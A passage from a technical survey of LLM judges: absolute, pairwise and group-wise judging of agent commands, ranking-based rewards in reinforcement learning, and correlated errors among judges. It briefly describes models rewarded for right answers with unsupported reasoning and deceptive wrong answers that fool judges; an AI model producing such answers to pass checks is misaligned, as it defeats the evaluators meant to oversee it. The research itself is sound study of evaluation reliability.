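Replacing TMAX-9B as the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, raised group-wise accuracy from 51.0% to 68.0%. That 17-point gain is more than four times the gap between TMAX-9B's best and worst judging formats. It also shows that TMAX-9B was producing good commands that it failed to recognize. But with about 20 choices per task, a strong judge can steer a run closely, so much of the gain probably comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's own skill at command-line work. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6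 Sol only in the group-wise format because of the cost, so the best format for a strong judge is still unknown.

They then trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairwise judgements, including the written reasoning. With the same model writing the commands, the trained judge raised pass@1 from 54.8% to 57.1%. On held-out tasks, it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 75% of pairs, up from 59%, and on the top command in 58% of situations, up from 39%.

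Another OpenAI model classified most of the trained judge's remaining clear errors as mistakes about what a command would do or whether it could run. In one case, the agent had to leave a web service running on port 9090. One candidate was a Python command that would first kill every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", then start the service. Its own command line contained both strings, so it could kill itself before starting the service. Although the trained judge was given both commands, it preferred this one, 7 to 5, because it checked the port and kept the service running. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the alternative, 9 to 2.

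### What each format costs

With eight candidates, the TMAX-9B judge wrote about 600 tokens per run in the group-wise format, 7,000 in the absolute format and 125,700 in the pairwise format. Pairwise judging made only about three times as many calls as absolute judging, so each of its responses was about six times as long. Much of this difference comes from the prompts, because the pairwise prompt asked for 45 to 160 tokens of reasoning, while the absolute prompt limited the judge to a short reason and a short prediction. The pairwise judge could therefore reason at greater length and also saw a second command, and either could explain its small lead.

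Kang and colleagues also tested pairwise judges that wrote no reasoning and answered only A or B. The score came from the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. The table shows pass@1 in percent with eight candidates, for three sizes of the TMAX model.

| Judge | With reasoning | Letter only |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5 | 38.1 |
| 4B, trained | 43.9 | 41.5 |
| 9B | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| 9B, trained | 57.1 | 59.2 |
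| 27B | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| 27B, trained | 76.2 | 74.1 |

Reasoning probably helps a little, though apparently much less than it did in mathematics. The 9B model sometimes did better without it, but only by four and six runs out of 294, which may well be luck. With four candidates, the same model did slightly worse without reasoning, as did the 4B and 27B models with eight. Writing more reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. When the trained 9B judge gave five responses per pair instead of one, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.4%.

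With the untrained 9B judge, single-letter answers cut the total output of the agent and judge by 63% but the estimated cost by only 21%, from $0.174 to $0.138 per run. Most of the remaining cost comes from input tokens. A typical comparison has about 6,500 of them, so the comparisons for a single step can take around 150,000.

Judging commands can still be cheaper than producing more complete runs. With the trained 9B judge, Mid-Harness matched the accuracy of choosing the best of five runs at about a third of the cost. Judging commands is also easier for a weak judge. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.7% when it chose among three of its own complete runs, but rose from 38.8% to 41.5% with pairwise judging of each command.

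For a stronger judge, a single group-wise call may be enough. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 Mini acted as a group-wise judge, choosing among ten complete runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. It read short accounts of what each action had changed on the screen. The runs it chose solved 60.2% of the tasks, compared with 49.8% for a single run and 50.4% for runs chosen by an absolute judge adapted from another system. The absolute judge scored runs from 1 to 5 and broke ties at random, so coarse scores may explain part of the gap. With two to five runs, the group-wise judge performed about as well as repeated pairwise comparison and used fewer tokens.

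### Judging only the doubtful steps

Mid-Harness samples and judges eight commands at every step, including steps where nearly any command would work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a less compute-intensive method on 500 real software bugs. A small 4-billion-parameter judge scores the agent's proposed action on its own. If the score is high enough, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the agent samples alternatives, and the judge scores them and picks the best.

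| Method, with the agent model MiniMax-M2.7 | Bugs fixed | Cost relative to no judge |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model judges three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Small trained judge, only when the first action scores low | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The small judge triggered requests for alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. The gain is about nine bugs out of 500. Zou and colleagues chose the score threshold on a subset of the same bugs, which may slightly inflate the gain, but a second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained a similar 1.7 points with a threshold not tuned for it. The cost figures exclude the small judge because it runs locally.

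This arrangement depends on an absolute score because the agent has to decide whether to look for alternatives before it has any to compare.

### A task that independent scores cannot solve

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, studied single decisions, such as which tool to call or which part of a web page to click. They gave some versions of a 2-billion-parameter model all the options in one prompt and had others score each option without seeing the rest. In both cases, the highest-scoring option won.

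On some tasks, a judge that scores each candidate alone must make mistakes, however good the model is. Suppose the task is to pick the median of three numbers. The right choice is 5 from {2, 5, 8} and 2 from {2, 5, 1}. The judge gives 2 the same score s(2) in both sets, and 5 the same score s(5). It needs s(5) > s(2) to get the first set right and s(2) > s(5) to get the second right, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

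Random variation in the scores doesn't solve this problem. If 5 outscores 2 with probability q, the chance of being right on both sets is at most q(1 − q), which is never more than a quarter.

The obstacle is the rule that the highest score wins. A program could have a model read each number separately, then sort the results and take the middle one. Reading the numbers separately is enough if a later step uses the whole set correctly.

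Li and colleagues tested whether models that can see the other options learn to use them. One task was to choose the tool with the median fee. The other was to choose the tool whose function no other tool shares. For example, if two of three tools translate Japanese and the third merges PDFs, the PDF tool is the right choice. Replacing one of the translators with a second PDF tool makes the remaining translator the right choice. The researchers built such pairs of questions and counted a success only if the model got both right.

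| Model | Ordinary training | With 10% median and unique-tool examples | Same, on unfamiliar fees and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each option alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads all options in one prompt | 3% | 99% | 83% |

The zeros follow from the proof. The 3% score shows that a model can see every option and still hardly compare them until it is trained on tasks that require comparison. A third design processed each option separately, then let the results interact in a small added layer. It also scored 0% with the 10% mixture. Even when these tasks made up half of its training, it got only 9% of familiar pairs right and no unfamiliar ones.

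### Mixed results on ordinary decisions

The same study compared the two approaches on five existing benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent for the best trained model of each type. The web-page rows include only decisions where at least one of the listed options was right.

| Decision | Number | Scored independently | Read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a function (BFCL) | 835 | 91.1 | 93.4 |
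| Decide whether the available functions can handle a request (BFCL) | 1,048 | 60.9 | 75.9 |
| Choose a tool for a described situation (MetaTool) | 1,450 | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| Choose a web-page element from up to 16 (Mind2Web) | 935 | 23.2 | 26.3 |
| Choose a web-page element from up to 64 (Mind2Web) | 1,127 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose an action (Open-Jev) | 500 | 62.6 | 41.6 |
| Choose a rating (Open-Jev) | 297 | 62.3 | 56.9 |
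| All decisions (JevBench) | 155 | 74.2 | 73.5 |

The two largest gaps are in opposite directions, and neither seems to have much to do with comparison. Open-Jev includes 105 decisions from a platform game that always offers the same seven actions, and the right one is nearly always to run and jump right. Each independent model chose it 89.5% of the time, while the trained models that read the options together never did. One of these answered with a letter and most likely failed because it preferred certain letters. This game accounts for roughly 19 of the 21 points between the two approaches.

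For the BFCL questions about whether the functions can handle a request, the right answer is "no" 83.5% of the time. The better joint model answered "yes" less often than the independent models, which helped on this set, but a program that always answered "no" would have beaten them all. These are also yes-or-no questions, with no rival actions to compare.

The remaining lead of two or three points for joint reading on tools and functions could also come from the format of the answers. Li and colleagues used one small model and had looked at the test sets in earlier rounds, so small differences are weak evidence.

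### Correct answers and best next actions

Independent scoring can be competitive with comparison on ordinary tasks because, in most of them, whether an answer is correct does not depend on the other candidates. In the cable problem, Tim saves $34 even if every other candidate gives 42. A solution that prices the bundle differently can show a judge where to look, but a careful enough judge could find the same error without it. The median task is different because the other numbers are part of the question, so even a careful judge needs to see them.

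The best next action lies between these cases. A command's value is the chance that the agent completes the task after running it. This depends on the state of the computer and on how well the agent will continue, but not on the seven commands that Mid-Harness is about to discard. Suppose that reading an error log has a value of 50%, restarting a program 40% and a certain repair 80%. The agent should read the log if the batch contains only the first two commands, but make the repair if it contains all three. Adding the repair changes the best choice, but the log still ranks above the restart.

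An absolute judge could therefore always pick the best command if it estimated these values accurately. A judge that only labelled commands as sensible or not would accept all three and have no way to choose between them. Seeing the alternatives can't change a command's value, but it can improve a judge's estimate of it.

In one Mid-Harness run with the 27B model, a test failed with a TypeScript error, and the agent was not allowed to edit the test. One candidate command tried to suppress the error with the "exclude" setting, and another with "ignoreCodes". The pairwise judge identified that the commands used different settings for the same purpose and correctly chose "ignoreCodes", after which all the tests passed. Its explanation was partly wrong because it called "exclude" invalid, although that setting exists and filters files. The agent failed this task in all three runs without Mid-Harness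 and succeeded in all three with it.

In another run, the agent's instructions were to represent a group of names by the alphabetically first one, "build", but the accompanying example used "compile". Two candidates investigated the conflict, and a third rewrote the program to fit the example. The judge preferred the rewrite by 8 to 3 and 6 to 2, reasoning that investigating would make no progress. Its prompt included an instruction to favor commands that change something over those that only produce observations. The rewritten program passed 11 of 12 tests but failed the one for choosing the alphabetically first name, so the run counted as a failure.

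## Rankings as rewards in reinforcement learning

The judges in earlier sections choose which answer to return or which command to run. In reinforcement learning, a judge's scores determine which answers a model becomes more likely to write in future. The usual training method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem.
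2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. Change the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If one of four answers is right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting this mean from each reward gives the right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though some versions skip this step. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of computation.

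GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so it compares answers even when an absolute judge scores them. With a correctness reward, the subtraction makes a group of all wrong answers indistinguishable from a group of all correct ones, because every answer in both groups ends up with zero.

### Four wrong answers

If all four answers are wrong, each gets a reward of 0, which equals the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. A judge could instead rank the answers from best to worst. With n answers, the answer ranked r gets a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

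| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage | Ranking reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Next | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Next | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The ranking makes the best wrong answer more likely. This may be useful if that answer has the right method and an arithmetic error, but it gets the same +0.5 advantage if all four answers are hopeless and the judge prefers the one with the neatest layout. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises +0.5 to +1.34. A lone right answer among four gets +1.73, so the best of four wrong answers would be reinforced more than three-quarters as strongly.

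### The case for rankings

In *From Absolute to Relative*, presented at ICML 2026, Niu, He and colleagues propose the ranking formula above as part of RLRR (reinforcement learning with relative rewards). They mainly argue that correctness rewards waste much of the training data, because a model learns as little from a group in which every answer is right as from one in which every answer is wrong. In one of their GRPO runs, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in training. The paper's ICML summary recommends asking which answer is better than the others, because answers can still be compared when their correctness scores are all equal.

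They also argue that rankings are more stable than the scores of an ordinary reward model, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose four answers score 3, 2, 1 and −14. The mean is −2, so the third answer gets a positive advantage only because the fourth scored so badly. With ranking rewards, the third gets −0.17. However, a ranking can't show whether the differences between answers are large or trivial.

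RLRR's ranking reward model is a group-wise judge that takes four answers in one prompt and outputs their order. For the math and logic experiments, Niu and colleagues built it by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,000 examples. In the training data, right answers always ranked above wrong ones, and an ordinary reward model's scores set the order among answers with the same correctness label. If those scores placed a wrong answer above a right one, a stronger language model supplied the ranking instead.

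When the correct answers are known, RLRR adds three safeguards to the judge's ranking:

- Right answers move above wrong ones, and shorter right answers move above much longer ones.
- A hybrid version of the reward keeps the correctness score and adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for rank.
- A right answer's advantage can't fall below −0.001, and a wrong answer's can't rise above +0.001.

The last rule changes the advantages of the four wrong answers from +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50 to +0.001, +0.001, −0.17 and −0.50. On math problems, RLRR therefore hardly reinforces the best wrong answer and mostly makes the worst ones less likely. The full +0.50 applies only to tasks without correctness labels, such as creative writing.

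### What the rankings contributed

Niu and colleagues trained two small reasoning models on math and logic problems, sampling eight answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight math benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles. DAPO is a version of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Method | 1.5B model, math | 1.5B model, logic | 8B model, math | 8B model, logic |
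|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, hybrid reward | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| RLRR, ranking reward only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The hybrid version beat GRPO by two to three points on math and by more on logic. Its lead over DAPO was smaller. On the 8B model, the version without a separate correctness score did slightly worse than DAPO on both subjects.

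The judge's opinion of which answers are better seems to account for less than half of the benefit. In a separate test on four math benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR 38.0%. When Niu and colleagues kept right answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered the answers at random, the average was 37.5%. These partly random rankings therefore produced 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained.

The limits on advantages may explain this odd result. If four wrong answers are ranked in random order, each is equally likely to get an advantage of +0.001, +0.001, −0.17 or −0.50, which averages about −0.17. Four right answers average about +0.17. RLRR would then make wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely even when a group's answers are all wrong or all right, restoring the absolute signal that GRPO subtracts. This can't be the full explanation, because Niu and colleagues also replaced the group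 mean with a fixed baseline, which restores the same signal more directly, and accuracy fell.

RLRR's advantage over GRPO also depends on group size. With eight answers per problem, RLRR led by 1.0 point on the math benchmarks, but with 16 both methods averaged 55.4%. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, every answer is wrong in 43% of groups of eight but only 19% of groups of 16. A developer can therefore get a similar benefit by sampling more answers, although that takes more computation than ranking the existing ones. Over 100 training steps, the ranking judge raised computation from 72.8 to 79.1 GPU-hours.

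The evidence for rankings is stronger on writing tasks, where GRPO has no correctness score to use. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the scores of two existing reward models, then with rankings made from the same scores. Switching from scores to rankings raised its result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Their own ranking model raised the result to 81.3, but they had trained it on different data, which may explain part of the gain.

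### CoRPO's minimum threshold

Garg, Zhang and colleagues argue in *CoRPO* (November 2025) that GRPO should never reinforce a failed attempt. With rewards of 0 and 1, it can't, because a wrong answer never scores above the group's mean. But it can with graded rewards, such as marks from a language-model judge. Suppose the judge marks out of 10 and an acceptable attempt needs at least 6. If four failed attempts get 4, 2, 1 and 1, their mean is 2, so GRPO gives the best of them an advantage of +2.

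CoRPO (correctness-relative policy optimization) replaces the group mean with the baseline

b = max(R_min_correct, mean reward of the group),

where R_min_correct is the lowest acceptable reward. For the four failures, the baseline is 6 and the advantages are −2, −4, −5 and −5. All four become less likely, and the worst get the largest penalties. If the marks are 9, 8, 8 and 3, the mean is 7, which is above the threshold, so CoRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO: +2, +1, +1 and −4. The model must first learn to produce acceptable answers, and only then do acceptable answers compete with each other.

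This rule needs an absolute judge, or at least a known cutoff. The ranking formula gives the best answer in a group a reward of 1 even if that answer is bad, so no threshold on the reward can distinguish a group where every answer fails from one where every answer succeeds.

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training a judge that reads two candidate solutions and rates each one. They compared GRPO, CoRPO and a version that always uses the fixed threshold as its baseline. The table shows pass@16, the percentage of cases in which at least one of the judge's 16 attempts was right.

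| Pair of solutions | GRPO | Fixed threshold | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, only the first correct | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, only the second correct | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| Code, both incorrect | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both correct | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Math, only the first correct | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Math, only the second correct | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

Garg and colleagues count the first two rows as the task the judge was trained for and the rest as tests of generalization. CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the training task but matched or beat it on everything else. The gain on pairs with two wrong solutions is especially relevant, because a selector that has to abstain needs to recognize such pairs. However, pass@16 measures only whether the judge reaches the right verdict at least once in 16 tries, while a developer usually has to rely on a single try.

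The fixed threshold averaged 81% on the last four rows, compared with 79% for CoRPO and 75% for GRPO, so comparing acceptable answers with each other did not raise the average. This conflicts with Niu and colleagues' finding that a fixed baseline lowers accuracy, though they trained models to solve problems and Garg and colleagues trained a judge. A later version of *CoRPO* reports better generalization from code to math and from math to code.

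### Ranking only the answers that pass

Rankings can also be limited to answers with the same outcome. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) use this design for questions about images. They are concerned that correctness rewards reinforce right answers with bad reasoning. In one example, a model works out that X = −11 but gives 10 as its final answer, and it receives the full reward because 10 is correct.

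One method, from April 2026, first checks whether each final answer is correct. A group-wise judge then sorts the correct answers into tiers. Each correct answer earns one point for every correct answer in a lower tier and half a point for every other correct answer in its own tier. Its total is divided by the number of other correct answers, and the average is subtracted to give a bonus between −0.5 and +0.5.

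Suppose four of eight answers are correct. The judge ranks only those four, placing A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their bonuses are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The four wrong answers each get 0, so D's reward is still higher than theirs. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them, as in ordinary GRPO.

Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four different rewards and tested it on 2,500 questions. The middle column excludes right answers that a judge found inconsistent with their own reasoning.

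| Reward | Right and consistent | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| Correctness only | 47.4% | 53.6% |
| Correctness and scores for each reasoning step | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| Correctness and an absolute score | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Correctness and a ranking of right answers | 54.7% | 55.9% |

Training on correctness alone produced more correct answers, but nearly all the gain came from answers whose reasoning did not support them. Ranking the correct answers removed most of these unsupported answers and also raised accuracy.

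With the same judge model, the ranking beat the absolute score by 2.4 points, or 60 questions. But the two rewards differed in more than format. The absolute judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer with plausible reasoning could earn nearly as much as a right one with poor reasoning. Also, only the group-wise judge's prompt included the reference answer. A fairer test would give both judges the same information and have them score only the right answers.

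The same difference affects the test of stability, in which Jia and colleagues had each judge reassess the same answers four times. The rewards varied 38% less with rankings, but part of that reduction may come from wrong answers, which always get a bonus of zero under the ranking method.

### Ranking failures below every success

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, applied rankings to agents that fix software bugs. An agent may spend dozens of steps on a bug, and a group in which all attempts fail is expensive to waste. Their method, behavioral self-rewarding, uses the agent's own model as a pairwise judge:

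1. The agent makes eight attempts at a bug, and the tests divide them into passes and failures.
2. The model compares attempts with the same result. It reads the commands and their output, but not the reasoning behind them, and prefers failures that come closer to the real cause of the bug.
3. It rates each preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry fit that gives strong preferences more weight turns the comparisons into scores.
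4. The system sets scores near the average to zero and converts the rest into bonuses.

A failed attempt gets a reward of a₀q and a passing attempt gets 1 + a₁q, where q lies between −1 and 1. As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failed one. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so only failed attempts were ranked against each other.

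For four failures with evenly spaced scores, the rewards are +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Wu and colleagues compare each reward with the mean of the other three, which gives the best failure an advantage of +0.20. A lone pass among four attempts with no bonuses would get +1. Their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Standard GRPO does, and it would give the best failure +1.41 and the lone pass +1.73. With that division, keeping the rewards small doesn't keep the ranking's influence small.

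The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on two benchmarks, averaged over three test runs.

| Qwen3 model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With rankings | SWE-bench-Live, tests only | With rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small, 1.1 to 2.6 points on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, but they appear in all six comparisons. The rankings added about 20% to training time. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the 14B model did better after 270 steps with rankings than after 400 without them.

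The order mattered here, unlike in RLRR. Random bonuses of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%, no better than training on tests alone. This fits the explanation above for RLRR's results with random rankings, because Wu and colleagues set no limits that would turn a random order into a penalty for failure.

Ranking failures also helped more than ranking successes. With the 14B model, ranking only the successes raised accuracy from 31.0% to 32.0%, while ranking only the failures raised it to 33.2%. This is evidence against CoRPO's rule that a failed attempt should never get a positive advantage. A failed attempt to fix a bug may contain many useful steps, such as finding the right file, whereas a judge's wrong verdict on a solution contains fewer.

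The term "self-rewarding" overstates how much the model judges for itself, because the judge also reads the correct patch during training. Even with this help, the judge's preferences agreed only moderately with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried group-wise ranking and absolute grading. Neither gave a clear improvement, but they did not tune either method.

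### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

A reward based on pairwise comparisons takes much more computation as groups grow. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training an absolute judge on pairwise preferences. The judge reads one answer at a time, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, so 100 answers need 100 evaluations.

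IRPM (intergroup relative preference modeling) differs from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model in its use of a critique. For each pair in the training data, the judge evaluates the preferred answer four times and the rejected answer four times, each time separately. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average score.

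Suppose four evaluations give the preferred answer 8, 7, 6 and 5, and four others give the rejected answer 7, 5, 5 and 3. The averages are 6.5 and 5. Each score is compared with the other answer's average. For the preferred answer, the 8, 7 and 6 are above 5 and earn +1, while the 5 earns −1. For the rejected answer, the 5, 5 and 3 are below 6.5 and earn +1, while the 7 earns −1. GRPO then reinforces the successful evaluations within each set of four. When people strongly preferred one answer, the scores must also differ by more than a point for an evaluation to earn +1.

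Song and colleagues first tried rewarding the judge in proportion to the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. Training collapsed because the judge could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart. The +1/−1 reward removes most of that incentive.

Across four benchmarks of preferences and correct answers, IRPM raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a judge from 73.8% to 77.2%. The best pairwise judge in the comparison scored 81.8%. IRPM reached 81.3% when it evaluated each answer eight times and averaged the scores, which also cut ties from 8.2% to 0.5%. Eight evaluations per answer is far less work than comparing every pair when there are 100 answers (800 evaluations against 4,950 comparisons), but more when there are only eight (64 against 28).

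Evaluating each answer once was enough in Song and colleagues' own reinforcement learning test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight answers, using rewards from either IRPM or the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. IRPM made eight evaluations per problem, while the other judge compared each answer with four others, making 32 comparisons. The model trained with IRPM scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. With Qwen2.5-14B, IRPM's rewards raised accuracy on the same exam from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% that another team achieved by training on known correct answers.

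Song and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated and comparable across sets of candidates. The scores are comparable in that adding or removing other candidates doesn't affect them. But the training doesn't ensure that an 8 means an answer is probably correct, because its rewards, like the Bradley–Terry loss, don't fix a zero point for the scores. The scoring guide in the prompt may help, since it reserves 8 to 10 for nearly flawless answers, and in the paper's two examples a working program gets 7.5 and a wrong physics solution gets 2.0.

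The benchmarks test the scores only as rankings. A judgement counts as correct if the better of two answers scores higher, and a tie gets half credit. One benchmark includes 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable results, which would be enough to measure how often answers above a given score are right, but Song and colleagues report only how often the judge orders each pair correctly.

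## When comparison selects a wrong answer

A comparer that has to pick a winner will pick a wrong answer when every candidate is wrong. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, 16 independent attempts have a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of including at least one right answer. Even a perfect comparer would therefore return a wrong answer the other 72% of the time. OpenDeepThink had this limitation on programming problems that its model could not solve. In reinforcement learning, the same forced choice can reward the best of several wrong answers.

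In theory, more attempts help quickly, and 64 would include a right answer 73% of the time. Real models gain more slowly because some problems are much harder for them than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

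Guan and Du separated this kind of failure from mistakes in selection. They used tournaments to choose among 16 candidates for problems from the HMMT contest and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows the percentage of problems with each result.

| Problems and model | No right candidate | Right candidate passed over | Right answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 57.0 | 1.1 | 41.9 |
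| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4 | 6.5 | 59.1 |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 13.7 | 52.0 |

On HMMT with GPT-5.2, a perfect selector would have gained one problem out of 93, while 53 had no correct candidate. On HLE, random guessing among five options would hit the right one at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time, but GPT-5.2 missed it on 72% of the questions. The model must have kept choosing the same few wrong options.

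### How often an accepted answer is right

An absolute judge can reject a whole batch, but when right answers are rare, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, about the rate at which GPT-5 accepted wrong olympiad proofs. Out of 1,000 attempts at the hard problem above, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The judge accepts 18 of the right answers and 147 of the wrong ones, so only 11% of the answers it accepts are right.

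Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that returns a random accepted candidate and abstains if there is none. Write a for the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s for the chance that it is accepted at all. With N attempts, the chance of returning a right answer is

S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is 0.018 and s is 0.165. With 16 attempts, the system returns a right answer on 10% of such problems, returns a wrong one on 84% and abstains on 6%. More attempts can't raise its accuracy above a/s, or 11%. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong answers.

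*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling when programs are accepted for passing incomplete unit tests. A weak model therefore can't match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it makes. If wrong answers carry a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

A judge that gives scores can exceed this ceiling if its top scores are unusually reliable. Suppose it gives the top score to half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. On the same hard problem, about half of the answers with the top score are right, so best-of-N accuracy approaches about 50% instead of 11% as the number of candidates grows.

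Larger batches also make it more likely that the judge accepts a wrong answer. If all 16 candidates are wrong, the judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers rejects the whole batch only 7% of the time. In Rho and Lee's test on film reviews, false acceptances under plain best-of-N more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

### Mistakes that candidates and judges share

These calculations treat mistakes as independent, but candidates from one model often make the same mistake. If 80% of candidates rest on the same wrong assumption, both candidates in a random pair share it 64% of the time, and all four in a random group share it 41% of the time. In those cases, the judge has no disagreement about the assumption to investigate.

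Sampling from several models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

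Judges share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five small open models with two prompts each as ten pairwise judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Even a unanimous vote of ten therefore carries much less evidence than it seems to.

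The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weak open models to a group of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, this mixed group's majority vote was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

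Shared errors can even make repeated absolute verdicts harmful. Suppose a fifth of wrong answers are deceptive, and a judge accepts each of these 70% of the time and each of the others about 1% of the time, so that it accepts 15% of wrong answers overall. A majority vote over many verdicts accepts nearly every right answer, up from 90% with a single verdict, but it also accepts nearly every deceptive one, so false acceptance rises from 15% to 20%. On the 2% problem, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 11% to 9%. If every wrong answer had the same 15% chance of acceptance, the vote would reject almost all of them.

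Iyengar proves that, given enough candidates, repetition lowers this share whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Knockouts with an unreliable judge

If only one of 16 candidate answers is right, it has to win four matches to win a knockout. If it wins each match with probability 0.8, it wins the knockout 41% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent judgements raises its chance in each match to 94% and its chance of winning the knockout to 79%. But if the judge picks the right answer only 40% of the time in each match, taking the majority of five lowers its chance of winning the knockout from 2.6% to 1.0%, because repetition strengthens whatever preference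 the judge already has.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, worked out when a knockout is certain to improve. They follow the probability p that a candidate still in the tournament is right. Write c for the chance that the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one. The winner of a match is right if both opponents were right, or if only one was and the judge picked it:

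p_next = p² + 2c·p(1 − p) = p + (2c − 1)·p(1 − p).

So p rises in every round if c is above 0.5 and falls if c is below 0.5. The table applies this formula to the model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts.

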